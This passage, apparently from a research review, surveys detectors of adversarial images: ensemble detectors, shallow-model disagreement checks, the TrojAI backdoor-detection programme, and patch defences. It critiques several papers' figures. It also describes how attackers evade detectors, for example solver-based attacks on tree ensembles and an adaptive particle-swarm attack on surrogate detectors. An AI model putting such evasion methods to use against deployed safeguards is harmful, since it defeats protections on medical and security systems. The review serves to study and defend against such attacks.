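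This problem would have been hard to notice when training on FGSM, because all three detectors had an AUROC above 99% against it for DenseNet and CIFAR-100. Many different sets of weights would have separated those images almost perfectly, including ones that relied heavily on LID, and there was no way to tell from the training data which would fail on BIM. In DenseNet, the middle layers were also the most useful for detecting FGSM and the last layer for detecting BIM, so weights fitted to FGSM are likely to emphasise the wrong layers for BIM.

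ENAD can still do well when one of its detectors is misleading. On ResNet with CIFAR-100 and BIM, LID also scored below chance, at 46.1%, but ENAD scored 96.7%, higher than any of its three detectors. The DenseNet failure explains only part of ENAD's decline. Without that setting, ENAD's average rises to 88.7%, slightly above the Mahalanobis detector but still below the one-class SVM at 90.0%.

Craighero and colleagues recognise that weights fitted to one attack may suit another poorly, and suggest voting or weighted averages as alternatives. But they tested voting only against familiar attacks, which don't expose this weakness of logistic regression. They also compared ENAD with JTLA, a detector that scores a network's layers without learning from adversarial images. ENAD did better in every comparison with a familiar attack, but in only 7 of 12 comparisons when it was fitted on FGSM.

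The journal version adds a harder test, using an $L_\infty$ version of CW that makes the classifier confident in its wrong answer. The limit on the change to each pixel value ranged from 2 to 10 out of 255. With DenseNet on SVHN, every detector that Craighero and colleagues fitted on FGSM failed. All of them did better when fitted on DeepFool or the original CW, and ENAD then did best at every limit. In the other five combinations of network and dataset, ENAD came second when fitted on the original CW. In this test, the choice of training attack mattered more than whether the detector was an ensemble.

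Craighero and colleagues expect the mixture of methods to make ENAD difficult to fool, partly because LID is hard to differentiate, but they did not test this against an adaptive attacker. Their harder attack targets only the classifier, although they borrowed its design from work on breaking defences.

### A random forest and a convolutional network on X-rays

Combining a shallow detector with a neural network comes closer to testing whether the two kinds complement each other. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) combines a random forest with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters across the image. The CNN has three blocks of these filters and takes the X-ray itself as input. The forest has 200 trees and uses statistics computed from the pixels,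 including the skewness and kurtosis of brightness, the entropy of the frequency spectrum and a measure of roughness.

The combined score is a weighted average of the two estimated probabilities that the X-ray is adversarial:

$$0.4\,p_{\text{CNN}} + 0.6\,p_{\text{forest}}.$$

Chahid and colleagues chose these weights by trying different values on validation data. The ensemble flags an X-ray if the combined score is at least 0.5. For example, if the CNN gives a probability of 0.3 and the forest gives 0.7, the combined score is 0.54, so the ensemble flags the X-ray.

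Chahid and colleagues tested the ensemble on X-rays from a collection of 14,410, altered with 40 steps of PGD. At a perturbation limit of 0.003, the AUROC was 86.3% for the ensemble and 84.2% for the CNN alone. At a limit of 0.006, the ensemble reached 91.9% and the CNN 90.1%. The gap shrank slightly as the attack became stronger, from 2.1 points to 1.8, although they write that it widens.

The ensemble also made fewer errors at its chosen threshold. It wrongly flagged 108 clean X-rays, compared with 138 for the CNN and 113 for the forest. It missed 244 adversarial X-rays, while the forest missed 313. Changing the forest's threshold could not have reduced both kinds of error.

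The forest may not account for all of the improvement over the CNN. Chahid and colleagues report that the ensemble takes 2.74 milliseconds per X-ray and the CNN alone takes 13.04, even though the ensemble includes a CNN. They explain that the ensemble's CNN is lighter. If so, the CNN tested alone may be a different network, and comparing the two AUROCs would not isolate the effect of adding the forest. Their search over weights is better evidence that combining the two helps, because accuracy was highest when both had some weight and fell when either had all of it.

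The attacker used the gradients of a CNN but ignored the forest and the rule for combining the scores, so the attack did not target the whole hybrid. Chahid and colleagues don't specify whether the attacked CNN makes the diagnosis or detects tampering. If it makes the diagnosis, the attacker was oblivious to the detector. If it detects tampering, the attack targeted only half of the ensemble, though the CNN's AUROC of 90.1% would then be surprisingly high for a network under direct attack.

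Chahid and colleagues call the forest inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks because its yes-or-no splits have no useful gradient. That claim warrants caution, because Bonnet and colleagues evaded detectors based on pixel statistics without computing the detectors' gradients. Chahid and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, but suggest that such an attacker might shape the noise to preserve the statistics the forest uses.

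### One method at several layers

An ensemble can also get variety by applying one algorithm to different layers of a model. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images as input and respond in words. SAEgis applies the same algorithm to three layers and averages the results, so it is an ensemble but not a heterogeneous one.

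A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few features from a large dictionary. SAEgis uses dictionaries of 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time. It compares clean and adversarial examples to find the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacks, then counts how many of these are active in a new image. It sets the threshold for this count so that about 2% of clean images exceed it. Only the selection of features needs adversarial examples.

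Combining layers helped a lot when the attack changed. In one test, SAEgis selected its features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and then had to detect a newer one, M-Attack. On a collection of ordinary images, it caught 35% of the attacks when it used the layer that passes visual information to the language model, 91% when it used the first layer of the vision system, and 99% when it averaged three layers.

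The medical image results below show which layers complement each other. Each figure is the number of adversarial images caught out of 100. No version flagged more than three of 100 clean images.

| Layers | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| First vision layer | 83% |
| Later vision layer | 56% |
| Connection to the language model | 30% |
| First and later vision layers | 79% |
| First vision layer and connection | 90% |
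| Later vision layer and connection | 88% |
| All three | 90% |

Adding the weakest layer to the best one raised the detection rate from 83% to 90%, but adding the middle-scoring layer lowered it to 79%. The two vision layers probably respond to similar details, while the connection holds information about the whole picture. As with LID in ENAD, a member's individual score did not predict how much it helped the ensemble. With only 100 attacks, the difference between 88% and 90% is too small to be meaningful.

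Averaging the counts from several layers can catch an attack that no single layer would flag. Chance variations in the counts for clean images partly cancel out, so the threshold can be set closer to the clean average. An attack that moderately raises the count in every layer may then push the average above the threshold.

Most of the gain from combining layers did not come from the sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* includes a simpler detector that compares a layer's ordinary activations with the average activations for clean and adversarial images. On ordinary images, with the same change of attack, this detector caught 4% of attacks using one layer and 100% using three.

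The autoencoder's advantage appeared when the type of image changed. With features and thresholds taken from medical images, the simpler three-layer detector caught every M-Attack image in a collection of everyday photographs, but its precision was 51.2%. Half of the test images were clean, so it must have flagged about 95 of every 100 clean ones. SAEgis caught 99% of the attacks with a precision of 90.8%, or about ten false alarms per 100 clean images, which is far fewer but still five times the intended 2%.

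Two features of the experiment may make the ensemble look better than it is. The choice of three layers came after a preliminary test that used some of the same collections and a third attack closely resembling M-Attack. Also, as in the X-ray study, no attacker tried to evade the detector.

SAEgis gives every layer equal weight, while ENAD learns its weights from one attack, and SAEgis coped much better with a change of attack. The two tests also differ in many other ways, including the images, attacks and features, so we can't tell from them whether the equal weights made the difference. Running ENAD with equal weights on its existing scores would be an easy way to find out.

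### Detectors from rival teams

The ENAD, X-ray and SAEgis results all concern adversarial images. Two other recent projects combined more varied detectors but applied them to different problems, so their results are only indirect evidence about adversarial images.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on networks with hidden backdoors. A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular mark on a traffic sign. TrojAI's detectors examine a whole network, rather than individual images, and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor.

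Several research teams independently developed detectors and submitted them over a series of rounds. Some detectors looked for odd statistics in a network's weights, and others tried to reconstruct the trigger. A heterogeneous ensemble needs this kind of variety. Reese and colleagues used stacking to combine the probabilities that each detector had already given for each network, without rerunning the detectors.

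They tried two ways of combining the probabilities. LASSO is a form of linear regression that penalises large weights,

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of detector $j$. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so LASSO also selects a smaller group of detectors. The alternative was a support vector machine, which used all the top detectors after a separate step had compressed their overlapping scores. In the first three rounds, which involved image classifiers, the ensembles outperformed the individual detectors on the test data.

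That result may be optimistic. Reese and colleagues used saved scores from the programme's test and held-out networks, so the ensembles may have learned their weights from the same test networks on which they did best. The researchers also counted every submission as a separate detector, including revised versions of one team's earlier work, which are likely to share errors.

Reese and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 to explain why combining detectors should work. Under the theorem, if each juror is independently right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. They expect a large enough group of detectors to approach perfect detection likewise. But the theorem requires independent jurors, and revised versions of one detector are more like one juror voting several times. Reese and colleagues also cite a later version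 of the theorem in which suitable weights make up for incompetent jurors. ENAD's failure on BIM shows how hard it can be to find those weights before the attack is known.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks on network traffic

*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) combines a wider range of algorithms to protect a network intrusion detector. Its six classifiers include tree-based, boosting, linear and neural models. It uses three warning signs of an attack, which are the uncertainty of the group's prediction, the variation among the members' predictions, and the Mahalanobis distance from normal traffic. ENAD applies the same distance measure to hidden layers.

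Used separately, the three signs had AUROCs between 13.8% and 54.9%, which Olukola and Rahimi take as evidence that no single sign is adequate. But 13.8% is far below chance, and treating low values of that sign as suspicious instead of high ones would raise its AUROC to 86.2%. A fair comparison between the ensemble and its parts should allow for this reversal.

Their most relevant finding is that different attacks need different weights. Disagreement between classifiers mattered most for attacks that follow a gradient, such as FGSM and PGD, with an average weight of 0.45. For an attack that disguises the overall pattern of traffic, distance from normal traffic mattered most, with a weight of 0.53. Using one set of weights for all attacks gave an AUROC of only about 58%.

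AMDS addresses this in two stages. It first uses the distance from normal traffic to guess the type of attack, then recalculates the suspicion score with weights learned for that type. This raised the AUROC to 94.2%. A similar step might have helped ENAD, whose weights fitted to FGSM worked badly on some BIM images.

The first stage correctly identified the type of all seven attacks in the test, but Olukola and Rahimi had used six of them to learn the weights, and the seventh was a variant of PGD that rarely succeeded. They warn against assuming that the perfect score will extend to other attacks. An attack that belongs to neither type would leave AMDS with the same problem as ENAD.

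Unlike the three image studies, this one includes attackers who know the defence. The system kept an accuracy of 94.4%, and 4.2% of the attacks succeeded. Olukola and Rahimi tried only two such attacks and do not claim a guarantee.

This kind of ensemble is also better suited to network traffic than to images. Traffic records are lists of measurements, and Olukola and Rahimi aimed for at least 95% accuracy from each of the six classifiers on clean data. When they moved to a second collection of traffic, they found that the defence depended on how well the classifiers performed to begin with. A linear model on raw pixels would often disagree with a deep network even about clean photographs. An image version of AMDS would probably have to give its simpler classifiers features from a deep network, as ENAD does, and all its classifiers would then depend on that same network.

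## Does disagreement between a shallow model and a deep network expose an attack?

Bagnall and colleagues trained networks to disagree. A defender can instead run a different kind of classifier, such as an SVM or a random forest, alongside the target network and have both label each image, for example as "panda" or "gibbon". If an attack changes the network's label but not the shallow model's, the mismatch raises an alarm. The shallow model doesn't need to be trained on adversarial images.

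The tests described below date from 2015 to 2023, so the networks in them are older and mostly smaller than those in use today.

### How ordinary mistakes become false alarms

A shallow model that often mislabels clean images will often disagree with the network even when there is no attack. Suppose there are ten classes, and the network labels 95% of clean images correctly and the shallow model 70%. Suppose also that the two models' mistakes are independent and that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

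| Result on a clean image | Share of images | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.5% | No |
| Network right, shallow model wrong | 28.5% | Yes |
| Network wrong, shallow model right | 3.5% | Yes |
| Both wrong, different labels | 1.3% | Yes |
| Both wrong, same label | 0.2% | No |

The false-positive rate is therefore about 33%, and most of it comes from the shallow model's mistakes. It would be 30% even if the deep network were perfect. Depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlap, the rate could range from 25% with as much overlap as possible to 35% with none.

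The detection rate is affected much less. If the attack always fools the network and has no effect on the shallow model, the alarm misses an image only when the shallow model independently makes the same mistake. It therefore catches 96.7% of attacks. But if one image in 1,000 is adversarial, only about one alarm in 345 is triggered by an attack.

About one in seven of the false alarms is useful, because the network mislabelled the clean image and a second look would help anyway.

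### Shallow models that copy the network

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) reduced the false alarms by training the shallow models on the network's predictions instead of the true labels. A model trained this way is called a surrogate. If the network consistently mistakes one kind of shirt for a coat, its surrogate can learn to make the same mistake, so the two models no longer disagree about that shirt.

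Their surrogates were nearest neighbours, a decision tree, logistic regression, an SVM and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent of the others. They then tried three signals of an attack.

- Prediction deviation raises an alarm if the surrogate and the network give different labels.
- Distance deviation compares their full lists of class probabilities by adding up the absolute differences. The result runs from 0 to 2. If the network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the surrogate gives them 30% and 70%, the distance is 1.2.
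- Confidence drop raises an alarm if the surrogate's highest probability is below a threshold, even if its label matches the network's.

For the second and third signals, Feldsar and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 5% of the training images. The first signal has no threshold to adjust, so its false-positive rate depends on how well the surrogates copy the network.

Each surrogate used one of three sets of features: the raw pixels, a histogram of oriented gradients, or the activations that enter the network's last layer. The histogram records the directions in which brightness changes in each small block of the image. The activations were usually compressed to between 16 and 64 numbers.

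No feature set was best for every signal. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, prediction deviation worked best with raw pixels, and confidence drop worked best with activations. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, surrogates that used pixels or gradient histograms were too inaccurate to be worth testing as detectors, as the worked example would suggest, so all the CIFAR-10 results come from surrogates that use the network's own activations. These surrogates are more accurate, but an attack that distorts the activations also distorts their input.

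### Results on three collections

Feldsar and colleagues used seven kinds of attack. Five were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and CW. The other two were JSMA, which changes a limited number of pixels chosen for their effect on the network's label, and an attack that builds one universal perturbation that works on many images. Different strengths and combinations produced 23 variants, each with 300 adversarial images for choosing a detector and 700 for testing it.

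For each signal, they tried all 31 possible groups of the five surrogates and kept the best. A group raised an alarm if enough of its members did. They also combined prediction deviation with confidence drop, and compared everything with four published detectors:

- Feature Squeezing checks whether the network's prediction changes when the image has fewer colours or some blur.
- MagNet makes a similar check with a neural network's reconstruction of the image.
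- PixelDefend estimates how probable the image is under a model of clean images.
- Subset Scanning looks for groups of unusual activations.

The table gives the share of successful adversarial images that each method caught, with its false-positive rate in brackets.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction deviation | 91.4% (2.5%) | 88.9% (6.5%) | 75.5% (4.1%) |
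| Distance deviation | 92.0% (4.8%) | 97.9% (5.6%) | 87.9% (5.9%) |
| Confidence drop | 89.1% (4.9%) | 97.8% (5.5%) | 82.3% (7.3%) |
| Prediction deviation and confidence drop | 93.2% (5.8%) | 98.7% (6.4%) | 93.3% (4.7%) |
| Feature Squeezing | 97.1% (3.0%) | 62.4% (4.5%) | 39.2% (3.0%) |
| MagNet | 100% (5.3%) | 91.7% (7.3%) | 79.4% (7.3%) |
| PixelDefend | 98.4% (5.0%) | 64.8% (5.9%) | 40.6% (5.5%) |
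| Subset Scanning | 96.1% (4.6%) | 79.8% (4.9%) | 58.9% (4.9%) |

Feldsar and colleagues report 98.26% for the combined detector on CIFAR-10, but its reported F1 score implies 93.26%, which also better fits the detector's results on individual attacks.

Copying the network reduced false alarms. The CIFAR-10 network is about 94% accurate, close to the one in the worked example, but the false-positive rates are between 4% and 8% instead of 33%. The surrogates did worse than all four published methods on MNIST but did best on the other two datasets. Feature Squeezing's poor result on CIFAR-10 may be unfair to the method, because Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce the much higher scores its inventors reported. None of the four methods is a deep detector trained to recognise adversarial images, so the comparison doesn't show whether surrogates beat one.

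Grouping different surrogates helped most on CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset. On a score that balances detection against false alarms, the best group beat the best single surrogate by up to 10.50 points there, compared with at most 2.08 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.11 on MNIST.

Detection also depended on the target network. When Feldsar and colleagues replaced the small MNIST network with a deeper one, the three signals detected between 98.5% and 99.4% of attacks, with false-positive rates of 3.3% to 5.4%. They suggest that surrogates may work better for deeper networks, but leave this for others to confirm.

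### The weakest cases

The overall rates hide large differences between attacks, as the CIFAR-10 detection rates show.

| Attack | Prediction deviation | Distance deviation | Confidence drop | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 83.6% | 68.5% | 53.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 83.0% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 83.3% |
| JSMA | 91.3% | 82.8% | 69.9% | 90.1% |
| FGSM, limit 0.2 | 67.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
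| BIM, limit 0.2 | 85.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, limit 0.2 | 19.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Universal JSMA | 57.3% | 57.3% | 52.4% | 47.6% |

Prediction deviation missed four-fifths of the PGD images, so its surrogates gave those images the same wrong label as the network. This was probably more likely because the surrogates used the network's activations. But confidence drop caught all of the PGD images, so at least one surrogate was unusually unsure of its label. The faint CW and DeepFool perturbations had the opposite effect, changing labels more often than they lowered confidence. That is why combining the two signals helped so much on CIFAR-10.

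The combination helped less on the other collections. It caught slightly more attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it also raised more false alarms, so its balanced score was lower than that of the best single signal.

The perfect scores against FGSM, BIM and PGD come from an easy test, because the smallest perturbation limit for these attacks was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 brightness steps out of 255. That is far above the limits Metzen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Versions of these three attacks also make up 18 of the 23 variants, so they largely determine the overall rates. The CW and DeepFool rows better indicate performance on faint perturbations.

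Universal JSMA did little more than brighten the whole picture. It fooled the CIFAR-10 network on only about 12% of images (some 82 in the test), but even the combined detector missed more than half of those. On Fashion-MNIST, prediction deviation caught 38.3% of the attack's images, and the other two signals caught all of them. The lowest detection rate on MNIST was 45.4%, for confidence drop against a universal version of BIM. Feldsar and colleagues say that their methods rarely fail completely against any one attack. That is fair for the combined detector but overstates how well prediction deviation works, since it caught only 19.9% and 22.6% of images from the two stronger PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

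The signals also differ in how often they flag failed attacks, meaning adversarial images that leave the network's label unchanged. On MNIST, prediction deviation flagged only 6.7% of these images, while confidence drop flagged 85.6%. Feldsar and colleagues want to catch them too, because they may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

### Choosing surrogates without knowing the attack

For the results above, the defender was assumed to have examples of every attack when choosing the group of surrogates. Feldsar and colleagues repeated the choice with examples of only one attack at a time. Groups chosen using only CW examples did worst for all three signals on all three collections. On CIFAR-10, groups chosen using CW, JSMA, DeepFool or FGSM had trouble detecting BIM and PGD. ENAD had a similar problem when its weights came from FGSM alone.

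A defender with no adversarial images can use a single SVM. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the single SVM did about as well as the chosen groups. On CIFAR-10, the balanced score for confidence drop fell from 89.2 to 83.7. The surrogates need no adversarial images for training, so a lack of examples affects them less than it would a detector trained on attacks.

### An attacker with a copy of the detector

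Feldsar and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker with partial knowledge, in what they call a grey-box setting. This attacker knows everything about the target network, and also knows which surrogates the defender uses and how the defender trained them. But the attacker has neither the trained surrogates nor the original training data, so it has to train copies on similar images. The copies were trained on EMNIST, a related collection of handwritten characters, in place of MNIST, and on STL-10, another collection of photographs, in place of CIFAR-10.

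Decision trees and nearest neighbours have no gradient to follow, so the attacker used particle swarm optimisation. This method keeps a group of candidate images and moves them towards the best ones found so far, using only the models' outputs. It looks for an image $x'$ that maximises

$$|p(x)-p(x')| + \frac{1}{cn}\,T.$$

Here $p$ is the network's probability for the true label, $n$ is the number of surrogates and $c$ is a scaling constant. $T$ grows as the surrogates become less likely to flag the image. The search stops when the image fools both the network and the copied detector. Feldsar and colleagues then tested the resulting images on the real detector, using about 100 images per collection.

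| Signal | MNIST, earlier attacks | MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, earlier attacks | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction deviation | 91.4% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 69.3% |
| Distance deviation | 92.0% | 16.8% | 87.9% | 51.5% |
| Confidence drop | 89.1% | 89.1% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

Distance deviation failed badly on MNIST because its average threshold was 0.85. Suppose the network gives "3" a probability of 70% and "8" 30%, while the surrogate gives the reverse. The distance is only 0.8, so the detector raises no alarm even though the two models predict different labels. Prediction deviation would have caught 80.2% of the same images, but the attacker had not tried to evade it.

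Feldsar and colleagues conclude that detection rates do not drop significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 92.0% to 16.8%. Confidence drop did still work well on MNIST. To evade it, an image has to make every surrogate confident, and usually one was not. The attacker used an average of 10,000.08 queries per image, compared with 51 to fool the undefended network. That average is so close to 10,000 that many searches may have stopped at a preset limit. If so, a longer search might have succeeded more often.

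This attacker is also weaker than a real one might be. The copies came from different images, so the test partly measures how poorly they matched the originals. The best CIFAR-10 groups for distance deviation and confidence drop contained only logistic regression and an SVM, and an attacker can compute gradients for both. Feldsar and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient-based attack is possible, but did not try one. They also don't report how often the detectors caught swarm attacks aimed at the network alone, so readers can't use the table to separate the effect of adapting from the effect of changing the attack.

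### Is the network's label at least plausible?

A detector can raise fewer false alarms if it flags an image only when the shallow model gives the network's label a low score, rather than whenever the two models choose different labels.

Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, did this with nearest neighbours on ImageNet photographs. They took activations from a middle layer of OverFeat, an early deep network, and found the 1,000 training images whose activations were most similar. The score for the network's label $c$ is the weighted share of those neighbours that belong to class $c$:

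$$s(c) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c]}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{d_i^2}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the class of neighbour $i$ and $d_i$ is its distance from the image. If the neighbours are all equally far away and two of them share the network's label, the score is 0.002. Carrara and colleagues found that a threshold of about this size kept more than 98% of clean images. The same threshold caught over 40% of FGSM images and over half of those from L-BFGS, an early attack that searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen label.

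Accuracy was 83.5% for FGSM and 86.5% for L-BFGS when the threshold was set so that both kinds of error were equally common. Without rescaling and compressing the activations, the same method scored only about 70%. The hardest attacks to catch were those where the wrong label resembled the right one, such as a wine bottle that the network labelled "pop bottle".

OverFeat had labelled every clean image in this test correctly, so the false-positive rate leaves out alarms on clean images that it mislabels. Carrara and colleagues treat those alarms as a benefit, and found that the low threshold removed about 10% of the mislabelled images.

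*Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System Based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification* (Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues, 2023) uses a random forest to check ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The forest worked on the images themselves, not on deep features. The detector flagged an image if the network's label was not among the forest's $k$ most likely classes. The network was 77.5% accurate on clean images, and $k$ had to be 22 for the forest's list to include the right class about as often.

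A longer list reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, because it is more likely to include the wrong label. If an attack picked its wrong label at random, a list of 22 classes would include it about 22% of the time. Attacks often push an image towards a similar class, so the true figure is probably higher.

| Detector | FGSM | DeepFool | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, first choice only | 86.6% | 97.6% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
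| Forest, list of 22 | 94.2% | 74.2% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Best of four other detectors | 93.7% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 83.1% |

These AUROCs are hard to believe, especially the high scores for the forest's first choice. A detector with a yes-or-no output, detection rate $D$ and false-positive rate $F$ has an AUROC of $(1 + D - F)/2$. If Alkhowaiter and colleagues calculated the scores this way, 97.6% against DeepFool requires a false-positive rate below 5%. The forest's first choice would then have to match the network's on over 95% of clean images, which is implausible for a forest whose top 22 choices include the right class 77% of the time.

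The choice of clean images may be part of the problem. Alkhowaiter and colleagues appear to count an image as clean only if the network labelled it correctly and the attack on it then failed. DeepFool succeeded 99.92% of the time, which would leave fewer than ten clean images out of 10,000. That would be too few to give a useful estimate of the false alarm rate.

The same problem would distort their method for choosing $k$, because a detector that flags images readily looks best when there are almost no clean images to flag by mistake. They assign a penalty or a reward to each kind of right and wrong decision, with different values for uses such as driving and workplace attendance checks, and pick the $k$ with the lowest net penalty. For DeepFool, CW and PGD, the method always chose $k=1$, which counts only the forest's first choice, even for uses where they considered attacks a minor concern.

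### Are classical models immune to attacks on networks?

Alkhowaiter and colleagues chose a random forest because they believe most classical models are immune to the usual attacks, which exploit the structure of neural networks. Their evidence is that four attacks on ResNet-34 barely changed the accuracy of a random forest and of nearest neighbours. They mention that attackers have evaded forests in network security, but they did not test an attacker who targets the forest.

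Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found earlier, in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, that attacks can transfer between very different algorithms. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, an SVM, a decision tree and nearest neighbours on MNIST, then made adversarial digits for each model and tested them on the others. The SVM misclassified 91.4% of the digits made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.4%. The tree was the most vulnerable model overall, with error rates from 47.2% to 89.3% depending on which model the attacker had used. The deep network was the most resistant, with rates from 0.8% to 38.3%.

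Papernot and colleagues also combined all five models in a majority vote. This ensemble of different algorithms still misclassified up to 44.1% of the adversarial digits.

The two results can both be right because the perturbations differed so much in size. Papernot and colleagues mostly used a limit of 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, while Alkhowaiter and colleagues used limits of about 2 steps for FGSM and 8 for PGD. A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold, and a change of 2 steps will rarely move a pixel across that threshold by accident. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out that the early transfer studies, including the one by Papernot and colleagues, did not examine how an attack's properties affect its transfer.

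The error rates for transferred attacks also overstate the damage to a disagreement detector, because Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. An attack evades the detector only if both models give the same wrong label. If the network labels a 3 as an "8" and the tree labels it as a "5", the detector still flags the image.

Even so, trees are easy to fool when somebody attacks them directly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to do this without a gradient. They wrote the ensemble as a set of equations and inequalities, with a 0-or-1 variable for each comparison in each tree. Some constraints keep the comparisons consistent; for example, a pixel below 0.3 must also be below 0.5. Others make each tree end in exactly one leaf, and a last one requires the sum of the leaves' values to give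 the wrong class. A standard solver then finds the smallest change to the image that satisfies all the constraints.

On a handwritten-digit task, Kantchelian and colleagues could consistently fool random forests and boosted trees with smaller changes to the image than they needed for any other model they tested, including a deep network, an SVM and logistic regression. They therefore call tree ensembles the most brittle of these models, despite the ensembles' competitive accuracy. A forest has no useful gradient, which protects it against attacks that need one but not against a search designed for trees.

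Other shallow models may do better. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) attacked logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST, using 125 adversarial digits for each, then added random noise to test whether the wrong labels would persist. Compared with the network, logistic regression had more images return to their correct label under a little noise, but more keep the wrong label under a lot of noise. Tabacof and Valle write in their abstract that the shallow classifier seems more robust, but they conclude only that it seems no more susceptible than the deep one, which fits these mixed results better. Their logistic regression also had an error rate of about 7.5% on clean digits, compared with 0.8% for the network, so using it to check the network would have raised many false alarms.

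Training can make trees much harder to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues added over 11 million altered digits while training a set of boosted trees, which became the most robust model in their comparison without losing accuracy. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) accounts for possible attacks as each tree grows. Its developers report accurate ensembles that were nearly insensitive to evasion on three public datasets. A forest trained to resist attacks might be a safer checker than the ordinary one that Alkhowaiter and colleagues used, but it would still have to label clean photographs accurately, or its mistakes would keep causing false alarms.

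## Which is easier to detect, a change to the whole image or a local patch?

Nearly all the attacks in the tests so far change pixels all over the image. A patch such as Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker leaves most of the image unchanged, so detecting it is a different problem.

A whole-image perturbation leaves a faint trace at every pixel, so a detector can combine thousands of weak signals. The trace of a patch is strong but confined to one small area, since the rest of the image is unchanged.

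Shrinking a patch to hide it also makes the attack less likely to succeed. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked 100 MNIST digits, trying every patch position and targeting one unlikely wrong label per digit. A 4 by 4 pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image, succeeded on 19% of the digits. A 6 by 6 patch succeeded on 45%, and an 8 by 8 patch, which covers 8% of the image, succeeded on 80%.

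### How averaging hides a patch

Suppose a detector cuts an image into 50 equal crops and gives each one a roughness score. On clean images, the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A whole-image perturbation raises every crop's score by 4. A patch that fills one crop, or 2% of the image, raises only that crop's score, by 100.

The change to the whole image raises the average score by 4, while the patch raises it by only $100/50 = 2$, although the patch raises the score of its own crop 25 times as much. A detector that uses the highest crop score instead is weaker against changes to the whole image. The table shows how many attacks each rule catches when its threshold flags 5% of clean images.

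| Rule | Whole-image perturbations caught | Patches caught |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 50 crops | 88% | 41% |
| Highest single crop | 17% | Nearly 100% |

The average works well against faint noise because chance differences between crops largely cancel out. Its standard deviation is only $10/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$, so a rise of 4 stands out. The highest crop score varies much more. A clean image has 50 chances to contain one odd-looking crop, so the threshold has to be about 81. The crop with the patch scores about 150, well above the threshold, but crops whose scores have risen by only 4 rarely exceed it.

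Crops from a real photograph resemble each other, so their average would vary more than it does in this example. The example still shows why a good detector of one kind of change may be poor at detecting the other. A possible remedy is to run both rules and let each flag 2.5% of clean images. Together they would catch at least 81% of the whole-image perturbations and nearly all the patches, with no more than 5% false positives.

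### Covering parts of the image

If a defender knew where the patch was, covering it with a grey square would remove the attacker's influence completely. McCoyd and colleagues don't know where it is, so for a patch of up to 5 by 5 pixels, they try the square in every position.

1. It covers a square of 7 by 7 pixels with grey and has the classifier label what remains.
2. It moves the square by one pixel and repeats this until it has covered every part of the image. An MNIST digit gives a grid of 22 by 22 labels.
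3. It looks at each block of 3 by 3 neighbouring labels in the grid. A block votes for a label if all nine agree and abstains otherwise.
4. It raises an alarm if two different labels each get at least one vote.

The grey square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it hides the patch completely in nine neighbouring positions, where the attacker can't control the label. If the classifier can still recognise a partly covered picture, those positions form a small block with the right label, while much of the grid has the wrong one. An attack that also produces a block of wrong labels is therefore detected, and one that doesn't leaves the right label in place.

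A clean image can also produce a stray block of wrong labels, which causes a false alarm. The full version of the method therefore uses the classifier's confidence. It discards the lowest of the block's nine confidence values and lets the block vote if the other eight average more than a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a block still votes for "cat" if eight of its confidence values for "cat" are 95% and the ninth is 30%.

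This design provides a guarantee that most detectors lack. If every block of a clean image votes for the right label, at least one of those votes stays correct wherever the attacker puts a single 5-by-5 patch. The result is then either the right label or an alarm, whatever the patch contains. McCoyd and colleagues counted the CIFAR-10 images with this guarantee at three thresholds.

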